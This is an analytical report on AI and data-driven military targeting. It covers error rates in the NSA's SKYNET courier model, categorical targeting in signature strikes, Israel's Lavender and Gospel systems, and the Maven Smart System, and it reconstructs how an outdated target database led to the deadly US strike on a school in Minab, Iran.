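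A *random forest*, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, did much better. When it identified half of the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18 percent of the other phones. After the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, this rate fell to 0.008 percent, but the model still missed half of the couriers.

Among 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent means about 99,000 false positives, the figure given in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The improved model would produce about 4,400, which the article does not mention. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is probably an overestimate, either model would find 500 of them. Couriers would then make up about 0.5 percent of the first model's list and 10 percent of the improved model's list.

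These error rates are uncertain. 0.008 percent of the 100,000 random phones is only eight phones, and seven couriers are too few to estimate reliably what share the model misses. The couriers the NSA already knew about may also have been easier to recognise than those it had not found.

The analysts were also encouraged that the NSA had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance, 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores, including six of the top 100. A random choice of 100 phones would have included 0.13 tasked phones on average, so the model did 46 times better than chance. It was clearly finding people who interested the agency. But the other 94 phones in the top 100 were not under surveillance, and surveillance does not prove that somebody is a courier. Some of the training data also came from the agency's own reports, so the model may partly have learned whom the NSA already found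 suspicious.

One slide identifies the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as probably Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his job required him to travel and to contact militants.

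Zaidan was already on a US terrorism watch list, so the suspicion did not begin with SKYNET. An analyst could easily have taken his SKYNET score as confirmation of the watch list entry, although both may have reflected the same contacts with militants. The NSA declined to answer questions about the program, and neither it nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would explain why Zaidan was on the list.

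Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called SKYNET "bad science" in an Ars Technica investigation quoted by Popular Science. He objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists with whom to train and test the model, and that the test would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for both. According to the slides, the analysts avoided this reuse for the couriers by testing each one on a model that had not been trained on his data. It is unclear from the slides whether they used the same 100,000 ordinary phones for both training and testing. If they did, the false alarm rates are probably too low, because the model had already learned to classify those phones as innocent.

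Ball's criticism of the list's quality does not establish what the US government did with the list. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had influenced decisions about strikes. The slides describe a search for couriers and contain no order to attack anyone. An intelligence service may also prefer to follow a courier to his superiors. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier, partly through phone-calling patterns.

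Just Security thinks the people who selected targets probably used such metadata as one of several sources, rather than leaving the choice to SKYNET alone. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but this does not connect SKYNET's scores to any particular strike. A precision of 10 percent would be an appalling basis for air strikes. It might have been good enough if the NSA used the list only to decide whose calls to examine, though that would still have meant intruding on thousands of innocent people.

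### Counting mistakes after a strike

In most uses of machine learning, developers eventually find out whether a prediction was right. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repaid a loan. Predictions are harder to check after an air strike, because somebody has to establish who the dead were, often in a place investigators cannot reach. Witnesses may have fled, and the explosion may have destroyed phones and papers that could have identified the dead.

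Even investigating every strike would give only the precision. To measure *s*, the army would have to know how many fighters the software had missed. To measure *f*, it would need a representative group of confirmed civilians, including many the software never marked. Human Rights Watch warns that when an army applies a technique like Lavender's to a large population, many of the data points remain unconfirmed. The lack of reliable labels makes such software hard to train and test.

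The precision an army reports can depend on how it counts the people it fails to identify. Just Security cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Suppose strikes kill 100 men from a suspect list, of whom 70 were fighters and 30 were civilians, and investigators identify 14 of the fighters and six of the civilians. If the army counts the other 80 men as fighters because they were on the list, its records will show a precision of 94 percent. If it counts only confirmed fighters, the figure drops to 14 percent.

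Counting the 80 as fighters is circular. The only evidence against them is that they were on the list, and the army then uses them as evidence that the list is good. Leaving them out gives 70 percent, which is correct here only because the 20 identified men are typical. In a real war they may not be. For example, an armed group might publicly mourn its commanders, making them easier to identify than a taxi driver or a junior gunman. In signature strikes, the attacker does not know who the targets are even before the strike.

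Failing to investigate who was killed can also affect later targeting. The blog emptywheel argued after the SKYNET leak that US intelligence agencies should have to account better for the unknown men they kill with drones, partly because the software learns from repeated rounds of data. If an agency records a dead civilian as a confirmed courier and trains the model on his data, it adds another wrong label to the training set. It is not publicly known whether the NSA did this.

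An army can better estimate how many civilians are on its list if, before it strikes, it draws names at random and gives them to analysts who do not see the scores and who use evidence the software did not have. The analysts should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", and the army should repeat the check whenever it changes the threshold or moves to another area. The reported check of Lavender did some of this, but the public does not know how the staff treated doubtful cases. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports about Israel's systems unless the military gives them full access. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that they use such tools lawfully.

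## When membership of a category stands in for evidence

A person can end up on a suspect list even if every fact in his file is correct. Suppose he is 25, lives in a district where an armed group recruits, and has a cousin in the group. These facts are some evidence that he belongs to the group, but they are also true of thousands of civilians. Armed forces attacked people on such evidence for decades before they had software to gather it.

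### Signature strikes and the "military-age male"

American soldiers in Vietnam used the abbreviation MAM for "military-age male". Colin Powell, who served there as an army officer, wrote in a memoir that a helicopter pilot who saw a suspicious-looking peasant would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as hostile intent and aimed the next burst at him. Zenko quotes the passage in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* and notes that the US military kept using the term without defining it in its doctrine.

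The passengers' sex also mattered in the first US targeted killing by drone outside a battlefield, in Yemen in 2002. An intelligence analyst had recognised the voice of Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, on a phone in a car. The CIA did not know who else was inside, but it knew that the women in the group were in a second car. An official later said that if the women had been in the first car, "we wouldn't have fired". The strike killed al-Harithi and five other men. Zenko calls it a signature strike, which stretches the term, since the CIA had identified its main target.

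In a *signature strike* proper, the attacker targets people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to fighters, without knowing who any of them are. According to Zenko, the United States adopted the method in early 2008, when it began letting drone operators strike convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders. That summer, President George W. Bush loosened the rules for Pakistan further. An official said, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

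Becker and Shane (2012), in *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, a New York Times investigation, describe strikes in Pakistan on training camps and suspicious compounds. Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria for these strikes were too lax, and joked that the agency took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. President Barack Obama disliked such strikes but let them continue.

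The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller believes that most US drone attacks were of this kind. *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (Heller 2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 percent of the 500 "militants" whom drones killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-level figures. This supports his view but doesn't prove it, because an intelligence service can also know a junior fighter's name.

Becker and Shane also reported that, according to several officials, the government when counting the dead in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that al-Qaeda was paranoid and strangers did not hitch rides with its gunmen. Another official objected to the reasoning that "there were seven guys, so they must all be militants".

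In ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, an unnamed official confirmed a narrower version of this assumption. If the government knew people in a house were making explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all the fighting-age men there were involved. This is more defensible than assuming the same of everybody in a strike zone, but it still depends on the government being right about what was happening in the house.

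The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied the broader version in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The summary states that males of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government does not consider everyone near a target a combatant. It also counts a death as non-combatant when there is too little evidence to decide, the reverse of the rule the Times had described. The two accounts may refer to different years, since the ODNI says its review methods changed over time.

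The ODNI counted 64 to 116 non-combatants among roughly 2,400 to 2,700 people killed in 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2009 to 2015. Non-governmental organisations estimated between just over 200 and just over 900 non-combatant deaths. The government attributed the gap partly to propaganda in local media and partly to its own secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how each side classifies unidentified men.

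### What automation adds

In Obama's first term, more than 100 security officials met by video every week or so to discuss whom to kill in Yemen and Somalia. Becker and Shane report that a name could take five or six sessions to approve. One participant, asked to accept that somebody was a "facilitator", wanted to know whether opening a gate for an al-Qaeda driver would be enough. The process was secret, though less so than the CIA's own process for Pakistan, but participants could ask what the category meant.

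Scoring software can apply a category to far more people than a drone crew can. The crew can look for suspicious behaviour only among the people it is watching, but software can search the data of a whole population, as Lavender reportedly does in Gaza, and repeat the search whenever new data arrive. A bad rule that would endanger a few people if a crew applied it can therefore put thousands on a target list overnight.

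The list can also grow from its own entries. Suppose a program raises a person's score for each contact already on the list, and three such contacts are enough to add that person too. The taxi driver is listed because he bought a militant's old phone. His mechanic already has two listed customers, so the driver becomes the third and the mechanic is listed as well. When an analyst reopens the driver's file, it shows the mechanic as a new suspicious contact. Each man's listing now counts as evidence against the other, and both count against the mechanic's apprentice, although the chain began with the driver buying a used phone.

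Developers can limit this by counting only contacts whom analysts have confirmed from separate evidence, and by recalculating everyone's score when a name is removed from the list. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether Lavender's developers took either step.

The driver could quickly clear this up if anyone asked him about the phone. But he does not know that he has a score, and he could hardly challenge it without approaching the army that is looking for him. The ICRC blog post *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, which does not give the organisation's official view, contrasts killing, which is irreversible, with unfair algorithmic decisions about jobs or loans, which people have at least a chance of reversing.

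### Proxies, missing data and unfamiliar behaviour

Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace bias in military AI to three main sources: society, data handling and algorithm development, and how people use the system. A *proxy*, a trait that stands in for what an army wants to know, can introduce bias from all three.

Proxies are tempting because many of them carry information. Suppose again that an invented population of 1,000,000 people includes 30,000 fighters, all of them among the 200,000 men of fighting age. Learning that someone is one of these men raises the probability that he is a fighter from 3 percent to 15 percent, but it also leaves 170,000 civilians under suspicion.

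Now suppose that half the fighters, 15,000 of them, live in one district with 40,000 men of fighting age. A man of fighting age there has a 37.5 percent probability of being a fighter. Learning that he knows a fighter adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone in the district knows one. An analyst may see his age and sex, his district and his acquaintance with a fighter as three separate grounds for suspicion, but together they are little stronger than the first two, and he is still more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

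Deleting sex and address from the data would not solve this, because a model can infer a person's district from where their phone is at night, and often their sex from their job and calls. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that a system trained on military records, in which men fill the combat roles, may learn to mark men as targets.

Women are less exposed to that error but more exposed to some others. The best measurements come from civilian software. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Human Rights Watch reports that their error rates never exceeded 0.8 percent for light-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the rates ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent, according to the ICRC's blog. These results are old and come from a different task, so they do not measure how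 often a military program would mistake one woman for another. But they show that a program can work almost perfectly for one group and fail badly for another while its average performance looks respectable.

The same blog post reports that 95 percent of the matches British police got from a face-recognition system were wrong. This is weaker evidence of bias, because when few people in a crowd are wanted, most matches can be false even without bias.

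A program can make more errors about one group than another because it learned from too few examples of that group. Google illustrated this with a program that learned to recognise shoes from people's drawings. Most people drew plain shoes or trainers and only a few drew high heels, so the program classified high heels as "not shoes". A person can see that mistake at once, but if a targeting program makes a similar mistake about a minority whose habits its developers do not know, it may go unnoticed even after a strike.

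More training data do not always help. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of an AI model that could be used in an autonomous weapon. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Further training data made it *more* confident in this prediction. One test does not give an error rate, but it suggests that rare behaviour is a problem because most of the added examples will again show common behaviour. Human Rights Watch also fears that a system could mistake a metal cane for a gun, or a blind person's failure to react to a visual warning for defiance.

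Aid workers and rescue crews behave unusually because of their work. A woman who negotiates safe passage for food convoys may phone commanders, visit their offices and travel at night along roads that most civilians avoid. A model trained on few examples of aid workers labelled as civilians could easily score her as a fighter. The problem is worse if the labels are wrong, and Lavender's training data reportedly labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. An army can check names against lists of aid workers and their vehicles, but only if such lists exist and somebody keeps them connected to the targeting software.

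### The campaign against "digital dehumanisation"

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found, calls these problems *digital dehumanisation* in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). It defines the term as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. It accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem. Its main concern is the *target profile*, a set of sensor readings, such as weight, heat and movement, that will cause an autonomous weapon to fire at whoever matches it.

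Article 36, a British organisation, argued in 2019 that such profiles repeat the faults of signature strikes. The legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting, which depends on context that a sensor may not capture. Detecting a gun would not establish either, even combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures, height and location, because civilians carry guns too.

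The organisation also anticipated that an army could order civilians out of an area before using a weapon that cannot tell them from fighters. It recognised that people who stay behind, perhaps because they are ill or have nowhere to go, may then have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to presume that they are civilians if there is doubt.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has criticised military claims of accuracy on related grounds, arguing that a weapon can hit exactly the person a system selected even when the selection is wrong. Naureen Shah of Columbia Law School made the same point about drones to ProPublica, saying that precision is only as good as the intelligence behind it.

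Human Rights Watch considers decision-support systems prone to errors similar to those of autonomous weapons. It would object to machines killing people on grounds of human dignity even if the machines made no errors, and better data could not answer that objection. The claim that categories lead to wrongful attacks is easier to test.

### Soldiers, armed groups and the question of membership

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that the law of war has always allowed attacks on members of a category. The 2016 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) says that combatants remain lawful targets while they queue for food, play games or sleep. Medics, chaplains, the wounded and those who surrender are protected, but an attacker need not show that a particular soldier has ever fired a shot.

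Human analysts also profile people, as the American crews in Vietnam did without any algorithm. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, accepts that bias is human but argues that AI amplifies it. Software is easier to test for bias than an analyst's hunch, because an auditor can change a single fact in a file, such as the person's sex or district, and rerun the model to see how the score changes. For now this advantage is mostly theoretical, since armed forces rarely give outsiders access to their targeting models.

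The comparison with soldiers works because a government enlists its soldiers and puts them in uniform, which gives an enemy direct evidence that they belong to the armed forces. If fighters dress as civilians, the attacker has to infer the membership that would make the attack lawful. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, explains that lawyers generally accept attacks based on membership of an organised armed group but disagree about who is a member.

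*Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's influential but non-binding guidance, sets a narrow test for membership of an armed group. A person belongs only if he has a *continuous combat function*, meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities, and everyone else remains a civilian. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight qualifies even before his first attack. Membership cannot depend on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error".

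The US manual also covers people who do for the group what support troops do for an army. Since armed groups hide who their members are, the manual lists signs that *may* indicate membership, including access to safehouses, use of the group's secret routes, and travelling with its members in remote places. The two tests classify many people differently.

| Person | ICRC guidance | US manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
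| Gunman who fights regularly | Member | Member |
| Bomb maker not working on a specific attack | Civilian | Probably a member |
| Cook who works full time for the fighters | Civilian | Possibly a member |
| Guest at the group's safehouse | Civilian, unless he has a combat role | Shows a sign of membership |
| Cousin who supports the cause | Civilian | Civilian |

In *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, a Just Security essay, Maddocks (2024) finds problems with both. An army's cook who has been trained to fight is a lawful target, so it seems unbalanced to protect a man who makes bombs for an armed group every day. But Maddocks, a law professor at West Point and former British officer, thinks the American signs of membership may catch people with only weak links to the fighting. Many come from court cases about detaining men at Guantánamo Bay, where the government needed less evidence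 than it should need to kill someone. Staying at an al-Qaeda guesthouse in Afghanistan may have been strong evidence of membership, but civilians in a town that an armed group governs may have to use its buildings and roads.

Maddocks also criticises the manual for not covering, at this point, groups with political or social wings, whose staff are civilians if they take no part in the fighting. Hamas, which ran Gaza's ministries, is such a group. The manual puts the burden on a former member to prove that he has left. Someone living under the group's rule may be unable to do this safely, and someone who was never a member will not know that he has anything to prove.

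The same program can have a different precision depending on the test used. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 people with close links to an armed group, 400 fight, 250 cook, carry supplies or make weapons, and 350 are relatives, sympathisers and civil servants. Neither test makes those 350 people lawful targets, so the list is 40 percent correct under the Red Cross test and up to 65 percent correct under the American one.

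Phone data are poorly suited to telling these groups apart. A gunman, a cook and a brother may all call the same commander every evening, and the records don't show what job each one does. Even if the broader American view is right, an army needs evidence of what a person does for the group. Huston (2018) describes a method that starts by treating everyone as protected. The next step is to determine whether the person belongs to a state's forces, belongs to an armed group or is directly taking part in hostilities.

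### "Affiliates" on a boat

The US campaign against suspected drug boats shows how broadly a category can be applied, although no public evidence shows that scoring software chose the boats. Since September 2025, American forces have carried out more than 60 attacks in the Caribbean and the Pacific and killed over 200 people, according to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026). The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many experts on the law of war disagree, and without an armed conflict, cartel membership would not make anyone a lawful target.

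Congresswoman Sara Jacobs told The Intercept that officials at a Pentagon briefing she attended in October 2025 said they did not need to identify the people on a boat and only had to show "a connection" to a listed group or an affiliate (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, 2025). They also said they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the standard of evidence. Some officials suspected that the government simply did not want to reveal its sources.

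The first boat had eleven people aboard, far more than smugglers need to move cocaine. In later briefings, the military described one as a member of a listed group and the other ten as "affiliates". Two officials who attended found the explanation of that term vague, but had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member could make someone an affiliate. When asked whether some of the dead might have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett replied, "They could be." US Southern Command maintains that every person killed was an "affiliated member" transporting illicit goods.

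That phrase merges affiliation with membership, which the law treats separately. The Red Cross guidance expressly rejects affiliation as proof of membership, and even the American manual requires that a person be integrated into the group. Unless the military has undisclosed evidence about the ten affiliates, they would not count as members under either test.

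## How buildings become targets, and why a school in Minab was struck

Unlike a suspect, who can move house and change phones, a building stays at the same coordinates for decades, so armed forces can list buildings years before a war and take their time studying each one. But a building's use can change, and an entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it may later lead to an attack on civilians.

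### How software finds objects and sites

Image-recognition software draws a box around each possible tank, launcher or radar dish in a satellite picture, and users see only the boxes that score above a threshold they choose. The software works better for tanks than for buildings, because a tank looks much the same wherever it is parked. A military storehouse and a school may both be two-storey blocks with flat roofs, and whether either is a lawful target depends on how people use it.

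*Change detection* compares two pictures of the same place taken on different dates. Software aligns them so that matching pixels show the same spot on the ground, then marks the differences. Many differences are just shadows or parked cars, so an analyst has to decide which ones matter. A new wall and a second gate could mean that a base has tightened its security, or that part of it is no longer a base. Someone also has to supply a recent picture and request the comparison.

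Software can also merge images with other data by placing every report on one map by location and time. A radar signal, an intercepted call and a drone picture from the same spot within ten minutes probably relate to the same launcher. Imprecise sources can cause mistakes. If the location of a call is uncertain by 300 metres, the software may attribute an officer's call from a naval base to the school next door.

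For a fixed site, planners may need none of this, because a record of what is there already exists. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A planner can use the number to look up a site's coordinates and description without anyone checking the site again.

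Such a database decays unless people maintain it. If a share *r* of the listed sites changes use each year and nobody updates the entries, the share still correct after *t* years is

(1 − r)^t

If, for illustration, 1 percent of the correct entries on a list of 1,000 sites became wrong each year, about 96 entries would be wrong after ten years. Some of those sites might still be military, having passed to another unit. Neither a more accurate missile nor software that only retrieved entries faster would reduce the number of wrong entries.

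### The Gospel

Israel's best-known system for finding buildings is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. According to Abraham's reporting, it marks buildings from which the army says militants operate, while Lavender marks people. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths in war, describes the Gospel in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) as a platform that used machine learning to produce potential targets. The system worked so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory".

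Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli chief of staff until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI system had produced 100 a day in the fighting of May 2021. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct. The Israeli military has said that the system makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the aim is for each recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. The military has not published the system's design or an error rate.

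The Gospel's targets also depend on judgements about people. In November 2023, +972 and Local Call reported that the army's targets included the family homes of suspected militants. If a home is a target only because of who lives there, a mistake about that person can get the building wrongly targeted. The software wrongly listed the taxi driver because of a second-hand phone, and that error could make his whole block of flats a target even if every record of the block was accurate.

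### The Maven Smart System

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current version at a Palantir conference in March 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. Stanley said commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this and can now do it by clicking on one screen.

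Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. According to Airwars, he also claimed that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In late 2024 Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by importance. After an attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

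Accounts differ on how much of this the language model does. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents, and says such models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. The Washington Post credits Maven with suggesting targets, issuing coordinates and setting priorities, and describes Maven and Claude as one combined tool.

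Even the smaller role carries some risk. If a file contains a ten-year-old description of a building as a naval facility, a fluent summary may repeat it in the present tense and leave out the date.

Anthropic forbids using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Trump administration called the company a "supply chain risk" over these limits and barred it from serving the military. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Washington Post.

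In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Airwars adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. No newer figures appear to be public. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures may well be too low for the current version. They also don't include the false positive rate.

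### The strikes of February 2024 in Iraq and Syria

On 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the US military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes.

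One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, and in January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter. His brother told Airwars that the family received no compensation.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, since an investigation can hardly rule out a tool if nobody recorded which strikes it was used for. Without such records, al-Rawi's death is also not evidence that Maven chose the wrong target. The car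 may have been the intended target, and the mistake may have been overlooking a man nearby.

Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used in choosing the target. Whitworth's agency has since created a standard label for AI-produced intelligence. An investigator could use the label to trace an error if it stayed attached to the file until the strike.

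### A school in a naval compound

Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Military Times), and it had once belonged to the base. A teachers' union representative told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*) that the school was one of more than 30 of the same name for children of families tied to the Guard or other state institutions. The pupils, all civilians, included officers' children and others from the town.

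Anyone comparing old and new satellite pictures could have seen that the building had changed. The Washington Post, CNN (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*) and Bloomberg, in a September 2026 investigation, each analysed such pictures with outside experts. For Bloomberg's findings, this report relies on the summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

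| Date | What the pictures show |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The building and the naval base share one compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall or fence separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrances |
| 2017 to 2018 | A play area, a football pitch and brightly painted walls |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people, apparently playing in the courtyard |

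The DIA's entry for the building was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval facility had become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Colleagues reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people developing targets did not know.

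The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the system. The Minab entry was not the only outdated one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these flaws, a spokesperson said its analysts' work was thorough but did not address the flaws.

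It is unclear exactly what the entry contained. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the approved target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether officials had mistaken the school for it. A former senior defence official said it would have been surprising if the site had not been in the plans the Pentagon had developed over decades for a war with Iran. Planners added hundreds more sites in the final weeks, and the newspaper could not establish whether the school was one of them.

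### Warnings and reviews before the strike

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior US commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, which also summarised CNN's account, quotes the message that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. CENTCOM did not answer The New Arab's request for comment.

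Several people could still have caught the mistake. According to Albergotti's sources, military lawyers examine the standing target list, and reviewers check the chosen targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a change-detection comparison. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to do so. US doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence, called *target vetting*. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

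The campaign's pace made careful review harder. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Assuming an analyst needed two hours to compare old and new pictures of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or five working days for a team of 50. The administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to a letter from 25 Democratic senators to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the CENTCOM commander, Admiral Brad Cooper (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analysts could also have started with the oldest entries.

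It is unclear whether CENTCOM had 50 people to spare. Someone familiar with its targeting told the Washington Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

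### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February 2026, a Saturday and a school day in Iran, American and Israeli bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school in Minab decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. Many families were still on their way when the first missile hit. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a teacher and an Iranian newspaper cited in Airwars's casualty record for the school (2026) put it between 11:16 and 11:20.

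The teacher said a second missile followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too. Airwars counts at least two missiles, Iran's education ministry spoke of three strikes, and the Associated Press could not determine the number. Experts working for CNN and the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk in video of the attack on the compound. The US Navy fires this cruise missile, and neither Iran nor Israel has it.

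A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that a US Tomahawk was aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). This fits the reports that the building itself was on the target list. The mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

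Estimates of the number of dead range from about 150 to 182.

| Source | Deaths | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | Most of the dead |
| Airwars, with the upper figure from the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | No figure |
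| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |

The lower figures are better supported. The prosecutor reduced an earlier official total of 168 after forensic work that included DNA tests, and Airwars identified its 157 victims by name from dozens of sources. Airwars also gives a minimum of 152, counting only people on the prosecutor's list whom independent sources confirm. Since Iranian state media first gave 168 as the total, the count of 168 children *and* 14 adults may come from a misunderstanding. The figure of 175, which Human Rights Watch (2026) traces to Iranian authorities, dates from the first two weeks.

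### Who or what was to blame

President Donald Trump initially suggested that Iran had hit the school, but in March the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as "human error in wartime".

Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images for missing the changes at the site or failing to enter them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the existing process, and an internet search would have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

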